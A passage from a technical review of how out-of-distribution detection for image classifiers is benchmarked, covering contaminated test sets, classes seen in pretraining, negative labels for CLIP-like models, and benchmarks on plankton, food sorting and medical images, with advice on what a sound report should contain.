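1. Remove every ImageNet-1k class and everything above or below one in the tree. "Frozen dessert" goes because "ice cream" is known.
2. Remove every kind of organism, because the tree is unreliable there. "Herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, for instance, but the tree does not place cattle under it.
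3. Widen each known class to the broadest category that still separates it from the other known classes, and remove what falls inside. If a classifier knew only dogs and vehicles, this would exclude cats, because the classifier might have learned "animal" rather than "dog".
4. Look at sample images from the remaining classes and keep only those that a person can tell apart from the known ones. This took 20 hours and left 637 classes.
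5. Spend another six hours removing images that look mislabelled.

The fourth step catches classes that have a different name from a known class but show the same thing. Nearly all pictures of an "aqualung", for example, show a scuba diver wearing one, and "scuba diver" is a known class. If one person did the last step, looking at all 31,807 remaining images in six hours, they spent about 0.7 seconds on each, so they probably missed some known objects in the backgrounds.

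Cleaning can also make a test too easy. ImageNet-OOD has no animals or plants, so it can't test whether a classifier trained on sea lions will reject a fur seal. NINCO keeps such pairs but drops images that its makers found ambiguous, and some of those may have been difficult images of new classes.

Rozumnyi and colleagues pooled the 2,715 images that passed Bitterwolf and colleagues' check of eleven older sets. EVA02-L accepted 12.2% of them, compared with an average of about 23% over the eleven full sets. Some of this difference arises because the cleaner sets contributed more images to the pool and are also among the easier ones.

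Contamination does not fully explain why closely related classes are difficult. After cleaning, EfficientNet-B7 with MSP still accepted 73.1% of the Hard images from the Semantic Shift Benchmark, 57.6% of the Easy ones and 43.1% of the iNaturalist plants. The hand-checked unknown objects from ImageNet's own validation set are even harder for EVA02-L.

Researchers still use the older sets. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) relies mainly on iNaturalist, SUN, Places365 and Textures.

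### A trained class counted as unknown

A test can also mislabel a whole class. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found such a case in a test on scanned documents. The detector switched off parts of the network, measured how a document's features changed, and used Mahalanobis distance to compare those changes with those recorded for known documents. The test treated memos as OOD, even though the network had trained on memos and the detector had used them as examples of known documents.

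The detector's AUROC was 0.326, or 32.6%. A typical known class would score about 50% if someone treated it as OOD, so memos evidently looked more familiar than the average known document. Balachandran then deleted the memos, retrained the network and fitted the detectors again. The table gives averages over five runs:

| Memos | Perturbation detector | Mahalanobis distance on the features | Nearest-neighbour distance |
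|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 32.6% | 55.5% | 63.4% |
| Removed before training | 91.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |

The experiments required retraining 35 models, each without one class. Of these, 20 classify documents and 15 classify newsgroup posts, so the jump from 32.6% to 91.1% is not a result about image classifiers.

For images, Balachandran tested four trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, leaving the networks unchanged and varying only which classes the detector used as examples of known images. The better of Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC between 25% and 78% when the supposed OOD class was among the examples, and between 81% and 100% when it was not.

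The second range doesn't measure how well these detectors would find a class that was really held out. In both conditions, the networks had trained on labelled images of the class being tested, so they had already learned to separate it from the others. Once the detector no longer counted that class as known, it could use that separation.

Balachandran used these results to derive a warning sign for this mistake. A test is suspect if a classifier trained with OOD labels separates the two groups almost perfectly while ordinary detectors get an AUROC below 65%. In the CIFAR experiments, this rule flagged 18 of the 20 deliberate mistakes and one of the 32 correct tests. Among 24 standard pairings of image datasets, it flagged only a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10, a pair he considers hard rather than faulty. Standard between-dataset tests therefore don't seem to contain this mistake.

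A score below chance doesn't prove that there is a mistake in the split. *Testing the Test* (2026) examines tests in which some classes of a dataset count as normal and another as anomalous. On CIFAR-10, several anomalous classes scored below chance because their images lay among those of the normal classes, even though the split was correct.

### Classes seen in pretraining

Balachandran's networks had seen the supposedly unknown class in their final training. More often, a network has seen the class earlier, during pretraining. Researchers often pretrain a network on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on a smaller set of known classes. If the OOD images also come from ImageNet-21k classes, the network has already seen those classes in pretraining, even though the final classifier was not trained on them.

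Vaze and colleagues found that a vision transformer detected unknown classes better than expected from its accuracy, on both the Easy and the Hard set. They pointed out that the model had been pretrained on categories from both sets.

The best-known gains from pretraining come from Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. With CIFAR-100 as the known dataset and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the best earlier AUROC was about 85%, and they reached 96%. ImageNet-21k includes dogs, cats, ships and aircraft, which are among the classes that the detector had to reject. Their results with Mahalanobis distance allow a rough check on how much this mattered:

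| Network | Labels used in pretraining? | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (BiT) | Yes | 87.0% | 81.7% |
| Vision transformer (DINO) | No | 89.0% | 88.8% |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuning stopped early | Yes | 88.7% | 93.1% |
| Vision transformer | Yes | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| Vision transformer with ResNet layers | Yes | 91.7% | 96.2% |

The ResNet-50 had also trained on ImageNet-21k labels but did worse than the earlier record, so having seen the classes is not enough. Between the transformers in the second and third rows, which have nearly equal accuracy, pretraining with labels adds about 4 points. Fort and colleagues suggest that large-scale pretraining makes a network less likely to rely on shortcuts, which would help with any new class.

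The gain also varies between runs. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) repeated the experiment with the plain vision transformer five times. The best run reached 95.2%, close to the original 95.5%, but the average was 91.1%, with a standard deviation of 7.9 points.

A better way to isolate the effect of exposure is to compare OOD classes that were in the pretraining data with ones that weren't. Bitterwolf and colleagues divided the NINCO classes in this way. The table gives the average FPR95 for two networks, each in one version trained only on ImageNet-1k and another pretrained on ImageNet-21k:

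| Network and score | Classes not in ImageNet-21k: no pretraining / pretraining | Classes in ImageNet-21k: no pretraining / pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, MSP | 70.0% / 56.5% | 69.4% / 51.1% |
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 56.6% / 31.7% | 60.6% / 26.8% |
| ConvNeXt, MSP | 74.1% / 61.4% | 63.2% / 44.9% |
| ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis | 59.3% / 31.0% | 66.8% / 52.6% |

Pretraining helped a lot even with OOD classes that were not in the pretraining data. With Mahalanobis distance, the transformer gained 9 points more on the classes it had seen than on the others, but ConvNeXt gained 14 points less. The comparison is rough because one of the two groups has only nine classes, but it suggests that most of the benefit comes from generally better features rather than from pretraining on the particular OOD classes.

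A network can also fail to detect a class that it was pretrained on. The pretrained transformer, using Mahalanobis distance, accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seal pictures as known classes, often as sea lions. A transformer that classifies all the ImageNet-21k classes labels 92% of the same pictures as fur seals, so the pictures contain enough information for a network of this type to recognize them. Fine-tuning on classes that include sea lions but no fur seals does not require the network to keep the two apart.

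### When exposure hurts

Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, tested networks pretrained on ImageNet-1k by different methods. They kept the features fixed and trained only a new last layer on CIFAR-10. As OOD images they used shrunken LSUN scenes, which the networks had not met before, and new photographs from 30 ImageNet classes, which they had. The AUROC of MSP with a ResNet-50 was:

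| Pretraining | CIFAR-10 accuracy | LSUN scenes | Familiar ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 90.73% | 90.34% | 95.77% |
| BYOL, no labels | 92.15% | 88.40% | 86.02% |
| SwAV, no labels | 91.93% | 86.52% | 81.05% |
| MoCo v2, no labels | 90.42% | 87.57% | 69.39% |

On the familiar classes, the network pretrained with labels is 26 points ahead of MoCo v2, although their accuracy is almost the same. Miyai and colleagues attribute this gap to how the features are arranged. Training with labels gathers the images of each class into a tight group, which tends to stay outside the regions that the new last layer assigns to the CIFAR-10 classes. Training without labels spreads them out, so some fall inside those regions. They found the same weakness in CLIP, an early vision-language model.

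The two OOD columns are harder to compare with each other because they differ in more than familiarity. The LSUN scenes are low-resolution, like CIFAR-10, while the ImageNet photographs are sharp. This doesn't affect the comparison between pretraining methods, because all four networks saw the same images.

Miyai and colleagues recommend applying nearest-neighbour distance to the pretrained features, without using the boundaries between the known classes. This uses detail that pretraining without labels preserves but the new last layer ignores.

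### Is it cheating?

Exposure is almost impossible to avoid with vision-language models. CLIP was trained on 400 million images with text from the internet, which are bound to overlap with test sets of common objects. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) warns that these models may recognise the OOD classes from training, in which case their scores would overstate how well they will do in practice.

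A good reply to this objection is to define an OOD image by the classes of the final task, whatever the network saw before, as Miyai and colleagues do. A firm that builds a farm-animal classifier on a pretrained network will deploy that network too. If the network recognises a fox because it saw foxes in pretraining, it has still correctly detected that the image shows no farm animal. Testing a network without that knowledge would measure a system the firm doesn't plan to use.

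The reply works for a claim about a particular system and the kinds of object it is likely to meet. It doesn't support a claim that the system can detect something new to it, such as a product released after pretraining. A paper can address both claims by reporting results separately for OOD classes that were in the pretraining data and those that were not, as Bitterwolf and colleagues did. This is feasible for ImageNet-21k, which has a list of classes, but much harder for hundreds of millions of captioned images.

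*Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* proposes specialised test sets instead, such as tissue slides or satellite images. These would reduce the overlap, but a classifier of everyday objects could reject a tissue slide by its overall look alone. A test of whether the classifier recognises new content would need known classes from the same specialised field.

### Giving the model names for the unknown

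A vision-language model can compare an image with the names of things outside the list of known classes, as well as with the known class names. Fort and colleagues tried this on CLIP, again with CIFAR-100 as known and CIFAR-10 as OOD. Given only the CIFAR-100 names, CLIP had an AUROC of 69.5%. Adding the ten CIFAR-10 names raised it to 94.7% without further training.

Rozumnyi and colleagues used the same idea on their 655 unknown objects from ImageNet's validation set. They call the added names negative labels. Let cos(x, t) be the cosine similarity that the model assigns to image x and name t, and let

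a(x, t) = exp(cos(x, t) / 0.01)

The detection score is the share of the total that falls on the known names:

S(x) = Σ_known a(x, t) / (Σ_known a(x, t) + Σ_negative a(x, t))

Suppose a photograph of a tayra, a relative of the weasel, has a similarity of 0.30 to the known class "weasel", 0.32 to the negative label "tayra", and much less to every other name. Because the similarities are divided by 0.01, this small difference makes the tayra term about 7.4 times as large as the weasel term, and the score is 0.12. If the list of negative labels has "teapot" instead of "tayra", with a similarity of 0.15, the score stays almost exactly 1 and the image is wrongly accepted as a known class. Negative labels therefore help only if one of them fits the image about as well as the closest known class name does.

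The results bear this out. These are the averages over eight vision-language models:

| Negative labels | Number | Mean FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| None, best of seven other scores | 0 | 77.8% |
| Dictionary words unlike the known names | 5,000 | 74.6% |
| Plausible outlier categories from a language model | 500 | 70.2% |
| Close relatives of each known class from a language model | about 19,600 | 58.6% |
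| The close relatives and the dictionary words | about 24,600 | 58.8% |
| The true names of the unknown objects | 522 | 13.8% |

The dictionary list was chosen to be far from the known classes, so it is a poor source of close relatives such as the tayra. To build the list of close relatives, the researchers asked a language model for 20 near siblings of each known class.

Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that the models represent the images well enough and that the missing names are the bottleneck. The first claim holds for most of the models, and the features usually contain the information needed to tell a tayra from a weasel. When given the true names, five of the eight models accepted fewer than 10% of the unknown objects, though the smallest CLIP model still accepted 33.6%.

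The second part is plausible, but the 45-point gap between the generated names and the true ones may also have another cause. The generated list is much longer than the list of true names and includes about 20 similar names for every known class. An image of a weasel, a known class, may therefore lose part of its score to the names of related animals. The detector then needs a lower threshold to accept such images, so it also accepts more unknown objects. Adding the 522 true names to the 19,600 generated ones would show how much of the gap is due to missing names.

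A deployed system could not use the true names this way, because annotators had to identify the objects first. An expert in a narrow field might come close, for example by listing every bird species in a region when the classifier covers only some of them. The method also depends on pretraining, because the word "tayra" helps only a model that has learned what a tayra looks like. The model can still label an unlisted animal a weasel, even if its features distinguish that animal from weasels.

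## Which test resembles the failures that matter in use

A developer needs a test whose OOD images resemble the ones that will cause failures once the classifier is in use. Researchers disagree about which images those are, and the answer also depends on the classifier's purpose.

### A new object in front of the same camera

Ahmed and Courville use practical examples to argue for testing with held-out classes. Naturalists upload photographs to iNaturalist, where software suggests a species. A photograph of an undescribed species should go to an expert instead of being labeled as a known one. A diagnostic program should flag a disease that was not in its training data. A self-driving car that mistakes a new type of vehicle for a familiar one may predict its movement incorrectly.

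A new kind of object can be photographed with the same camera as the familiar ones. On iNaturalist, a beetle species the classifier wasn't trained on is photographed with the same phones as the known species, so the look of the photo doesn't show that the beetle is new. A within-dataset test reproduces this situation, unlike a test that uses house numbers as the unfamiliar images. Ahmed and Courville conclude that a classifier should tolerate a change of camera or image compression but flag a change of object.

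Which changes are relevant depends on the task. A bed in the middle of a kitchen is an anomaly for a scene classifier, but an object classifier should still recognise the bed. If the kitchen lowered the object classifier's confidence, the classifier would be biased towards familiar surroundings.

### Other things that reach a classifier

Tests that use held-out classes miss much of what can go wrong in use, such as a dirty lens, a damaged file, or someone uploading the wrong picture. The unknown inputs a system meets also don't form a single class, which was Cottier's objection to holding out only one.

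He also cites a reason to expect trouble with very strange inputs. In 2019, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf showed that a common type of network can become more confident as an input moves away from the training data. These networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Far enough along any straight line in the space of inputs, no unit switches on or off any more, and each logit changes at a constant rate:

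z_k(t) = a_k + b_k · t

where t is the distance along the line. The class with the largest b_k pulls steadily ahead of the others, and its probability approaches 100%. Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their logits grows in proportion to distance. If the gap is 0.5 at one point, MSP is 62% there and 99.3% ten times as far out.

Pixel values have a fixed range, so no real image lies arbitrarily far from the training data. The argument shows that high confidence on strange inputs is possible, but not how often it occurs. It did occur in Cottier's Tiny ImageNet classifiers, which were no better than chance at detecting random noise. He grants that noise is unrealistic but considers it useful for diagnosis, because a detector that handles one kind of noise much better than another probably has a systematic bias.

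In *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024) object to held-out classes because they require retraining, but also criticise between-dataset tests. A scene classifier trained on Places365 labelled an ImageNet "alp" as a mountain and a "mountain tent" as a campsite. A test based on which dataset an image came from counts both as errors, though most users would accept the answers.

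### A familiar object that looks different

Ahmed and Courville's rule about cameras is controversial in medicine. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) argue that a detector for medical images should be able to flag a covariate shift even when the classifier knows the diagnosis. Privacy rules limit the training data, so a classifier may not work on images from a new scanner, and detecting the change can be more useful than hoping the classifier still works. Their example is a classifier trained on X-rays, which may still work on a low-contrast X-ray but will probably fail on a CT scan, although the possible diagnoses are the same.

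*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* proposes judging a detector by whether it catches the classifier's mistakes. By this standard, the detector should accept an image from a new scanner if the classifier labels it correctly and flag it otherwise. It should always flag an image of a new class, because every label the classifier can give is wrong.

The paper's measure ranks all images by detection score, accepts the top share and calculates the error rate among the accepted images. It then averages this error rate over all possible shares. The table gives the averages for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100:

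| Test images | MSP | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-100 images | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New kinds within known categories | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because the mix of images differs between rows. Mahalanobis distance is better on two of the three sets of new classes, but its average error is more than twice as high on new kinds within known categories. Across all the paper's datasets, no method beat the softmax baselines over the whole range of failures.

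The third row also comes from holding out classes. The classifier learned broad categories, each with one class missing, such as flowers without tulips. Calling a tulip a flower is correct, so a detector that rejects the tulip is wrong. A held-out class is unknown only if none of the classifier's labels fit it.

Judging a detector by the classifier's mistakes is less reliable when there are few classes, because the classifier is more often right by chance. A classifier that separates healthy brains from those with Alzheimer's disease would be right about half the time on scans it can't read, if the two groups were equally common. Those lucky guesses would count as successes, but a doctor should not trust them. A better rule is to flag images from a new scanner until measurements show that the classifier remains accurate on them.

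### What the wrong test costs

Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 images, of which 100 show unknown classes, and its threshold accepts 95% of the known ones. The detector then flags 5% of the 9,900 known images by mistake, which makes 495 false alarms. How many unknowns it catches depends on what they look like. The strongest ImageNet classifier described earlier had an FPR95 of 1.2% on plant photographs and 65% on unknown objects from ImageNet's own validation set:

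| | Unknowns like the plants | Unknowns like those in ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown images caught | 99 | 35 |
| Unknown images missed | 1 | 65 |
| False alarms | 495 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are genuine | 17% | 7% |

A team that tested only on the plants would expect to miss one unknown but would miss 65. They would get little warning from the number of alarms, which would fall only from 594 to 530. False alarms depend on the known images and the threshold, so their number stays the same whatever the unknowns are.

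The two results could also lead the team to different decisions about whether to use the detector. With unknowns like the plants, the team reviews five false alarms for each unknown it catches, and with unknowns like those in ImageNet, it reviews 14. Reviewing 14 may be acceptable for a rare disease but a waste of time for holiday photographs.

The share of unknown images also matters. At an FPR95 of 65%, 44% of alarms are correct if one image in ten is unknown, but only 0.7% are correct if one in a thousand is. Ahmed and Courville prefer average precision because they assume unknowns are rare. That assumption fails in some applications, including the first of the three below.

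### Plankton from one bay

Han, He and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, use a collection of underwater images from Daya Bay, near Shenzhen. Some of the animals there, such as jellyfish, can clog the cooling systems of a nuclear power plant. Han and colleagues divided the 92 classes into three groups:

- 54 known classes, mostly plankton that are common or important to monitor;
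- 26 near-OOD classes, mostly plankton that are rarer or less important;
- 12 far-OOD classes, such as bubbles, fish eggs, body fragments and drifting particles.

As a second far-OOD test, they used seven outside datasets, including CIFAR-10, SVHN and Places365. The first two OOD groups come from the same collection as the known images, and the outside datasets obviously don't. They trained nine networks from scratch, so no earlier training could have exposed them to the OOD classes. These are AUROC figures for five of the 22 detectors:

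| Detector | Unknown plankton | Bubbles and particles | Outside datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 94.41% | 93.54% | 87.58% |
| Energy | 94.73% | 87.53% | 94.05% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 94.85% | 95.17% | 98.13% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 93.40% | 96.67% | 99.98% |
| ViM | 96.26% | 97.57% | 99.97% |

Mahalanobis distance shows the usual gap clearly. With the same network design, its FPR95 is 0% on the outside datasets and 44.6% on unknown plankton. Someone who tested only on the outside datasets would have missed the failures on unknown plankton.

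For MSP the order is reversed, and 16 of the 22 detectors did worse on bubbles and particles than on unknown plankton. Some of these differences may come from the choice of network. Han and colleagues report each detector with the network that gave it the best results, and they chose separately for the near and far tests. The energy score, for example, uses a convolutional network in the first column and a vision transformer in the other two. Choosing networks by their test results also makes all the figures somewhat optimistic.

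Another doubt is that some known and unknown classes contain the same animal. One known class is a type of copepod carrying eggs, and the same type without eggs is an unknown class. Similarly, parts of the sea creature *Oikopleura* are known and the whole animal is unknown. A detector that accepts these "unknown" images has recognised the right animal, so although the labels are correct, the test measures something other than the ability to notice a new species.

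In this application, most images are unwanted. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 images are unwanted and all of these resemble the bubbles and particles. At a threshold that keeps 95% of the known plankton, ViM accepts 13.8% of such images. It would therefore keep 950 of the 1,000 plankton images and about 1,240 unwanted ones. More than half of the accepted images would be unwanted, even though the AUROC is 97.6%.

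### Food and rubbish in one sorting machine

In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) control the imaging process more tightly. They dropped food and other small objects through a prototype industrial sorting machine, which photographed each one in free fall against a blue background. The dataset has 3.1 million images in 444 classes, 387 of which are food.

They defined four classification tasks: 7 classes of almond product, 12 varieties of wheat, 29 kinds of seed and kernel, and 324 kinds of undamaged food. For each task, the near-OOD images show other food, and the far-OOD images show things such as glass, stones and cigarette butts. Both come from the same machine. There are also "extreme" images from four public datasets and "synthetic" ones that imitate faults such as camera failure. The table gives AUROC averaged over the four tasks and two small networks:

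| Detector | Other food | Non-food objects | Public datasets | Simulated faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 88.13% | 94.03% | 99.99% | 99.88% |
| ViM | 85.53% | 93.57% | 97.12% | 96.35% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 84.32% | 92.47% | 96.32% | 93.96% |
| MSP | 79.90% | 85.90% | 81.02% | 77.65% |
| Energy | 77.59% | 84.65% | 69.26% | 69.28% |

All 22 detectors scored lower on other food than on non-food objects. The camera is the same for both groups, so the near/far gap must come mostly from the objects. Lighting may still contribute a little, because it is set for food and can overexpose glass.

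The last two columns support Cottier's objection. Energy does worse on pictures from other datasets and on simulated faults than on unfamiliar food. A developer who tested only on held-out food would not discover this.

GRAM, the best detector overall, still made some mistakes that are hard to excuse. In the almond task with one of the networks, it accepted 93.4% of rye flakes, which do look similar, but also 90.6% of wood pellets and 57.6% of cigarette butts.

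Krumpl and colleagues argue that a threshold accepting 95% of known images is too wasteful for a factory because it would discard one good almond in twenty. They propose FPR99, the share of OOD images that pass when the threshold accepts 99% of known ones. For GRAM on other food, that share rises from 35.7% at the 95% threshold to 54.6% at the 99% threshold. In the earlier example with 100 unknowns among 10,000 images, the 99% threshold would cut false alarms from 495 to 99 but reduce the unknowns caught from 64 to 45. The share of alarms that are genuine would rise from 11% to 31%.

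They also checked whether the background reveals the class. When they covered the almonds in blue and retrained the classifier, its accuracy dropped from 95.6% to 18.8% and was exactly the same on every version of the test set, which suggests that it always gave the same answer. They found similar results for wheat. The check covers only the known classes, so a detector could still benefit from a difference in background between food and non-food.

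### Medical images from many scanners

Gutbrod and colleagues assembled 14 datasets into three benchmarks and ran 24 post-hoc detectors on them. The classifiers identify dividing cells in tissue samples, instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Most of the OOD images come from other hospitals or equipment, so the imaging process usually changes along with the content.

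The tissue benchmark has two exceptions. Two of its near-OOD groups show other types of tumour, but come from the same institute and scanner as the known images, with the same staining. This makes it possible to separate the effects of a new tumour and new equipment. The table groups the detailed results in the supplement to *OpenMIBOOD* and gives the average AUROC for each group. The first detector combines Mahalanobis distances from many layers of the network:

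| What differs from the known images | Mahalanobis, many layers | ViM | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner only | 99.2% | 59.7% | 53.4% |
| Tumour type only | 72.6% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Tumour type and equipment or staining | 99.5% | 65.2% | 55.5% |
| Different medical procedure | 100.0% | 84.8% | 80.9% |

The many-layer detector ranked first overall, with an average near-OOD AUROC of 96.1% over the three benchmarks. On the tissue images, however, it mainly detects changes in equipment. It scores nearly perfectly when only the scanner is new, but 72.6% when the tumour is new and the scanner is the same. Gutbrod and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and point out that this detector uses early layers, which respond to simple features such as edges and colours.

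The tuning probably encouraged this. The detector used a validation sample to learn how much weight to give each layer, and that sample included OOD images from the same datasets as the near-OOD tests. Five of the seven tissue groups in the sample differed from the known images in equipment or staining as well as tumour type.

This detector is excellent for a hospital that wants to know when someone has installed a new scanner, but not for a pathologist who needs a warning about an unfamiliar tumour. The average of 96.1% would mislead the pathologist.

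All 24 detectors still do better on far-OOD than on near-OOD images for tissue, and 22 do for brain scans. For surgery videos, 19 of the 24 do worse on the far-OOD images. MSP, for example, has an AUROC of 50.2% on the near-OOD images, which show other instruments and operations, and 32.5% on the far-OOD images, which show bowel polyps and eye surgery. The classifier confidently assigned many of the polyp pictures to its "no instrument" class. Only ten of the 1,000 polyp pictures contain an instrument, so that answer is correct for nearly all of them, and the failure-detection standard counts accepting a correct answer as correct.

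The three benchmarks only partly support the case for testing with held-out classes. ICONIC-444, which keeps the camera fixed, shows that similar objects are harder to reject than different ones, and the tissue images show how much a change of equipment can inflate measured performance. But the most distant images are not reliably the easiest to reject, especially for detection scores based on logits.

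### What a sound report should contain

Since each test can miss failures that the other one reveals, a report should give both. Several requirements follow from the ways in which the comparison can go wrong:

- **The same model for both tests.** A developer can run both tests on the classifier trained without the held-out classes, then repeat the between-dataset test on the full one to see whether its behaviour has changed.
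- **Identical preparation of all images.** A classifier trained on the backgrounds alone, as in the almond check, can reveal leftover differences if it compares known with OOD images.
- **Several splits, with the spread of results.** Cottier's ten random halves of CIFAR-10 gave MSP scores 13 points apart.
- **A check of the labels.** For ICONIC-444, people who had not built the dataset inspected 63,936 images and found 25 unexpected objects. No such inspection can tell apart wheat varieties that look alike, for which Krumpl and colleagues relied on the suppliers' records.
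- **The data used in pretraining.** Gutbrod and colleagues started from networks trained on ImageNet-1k or, for brain scans, on videos of human actions. A reader can judge from this whether the network is likely to have met the OOD classes before.

The report should also state the share of OOD images in each test. In Gutbrod and colleagues' surgery benchmark, the OOD sets are on average 59 times as large as the set of known images, although they expect known images to outnumber OOD images in a clinic. On one set of unfamiliar instruments, ViM's average precision is 99.7% when OOD images are the positives and 2.5% when known images are. Its AUROC is 68.4%, so the first figure mostly reflects how many OOD images there are. A developer can avoid this problem by recalculating precision for the share expected in use, as in the example with 10,000 images.

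Readers also need to know which of the two definitions of FPR95 a report uses. Han and colleagues give both. For OpenMax on unknown plankton, FPR95 is 89.0% when the threshold is set using the known images and 17.3% when it is set using the OOD images. Gutbrod and colleagues describe their threshold as the one at which 95% of known images are classified correctly. However, the rates in their tissue results all correspond to whole numbers out of 251, the number of known test images, so they seem to be shares of known images wrongly flagged as OOD.

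Even rounding can affect a comparison of detectors. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* found that the usual 32-bit format rounds many top probabilities to exactly 1, so MSP can't rank those images. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64 bits raised the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers from 85.9% to 94.9%. A new detector could therefore beat 32-bit MSP by several points without recognising failures any better than 64-bit MSP.
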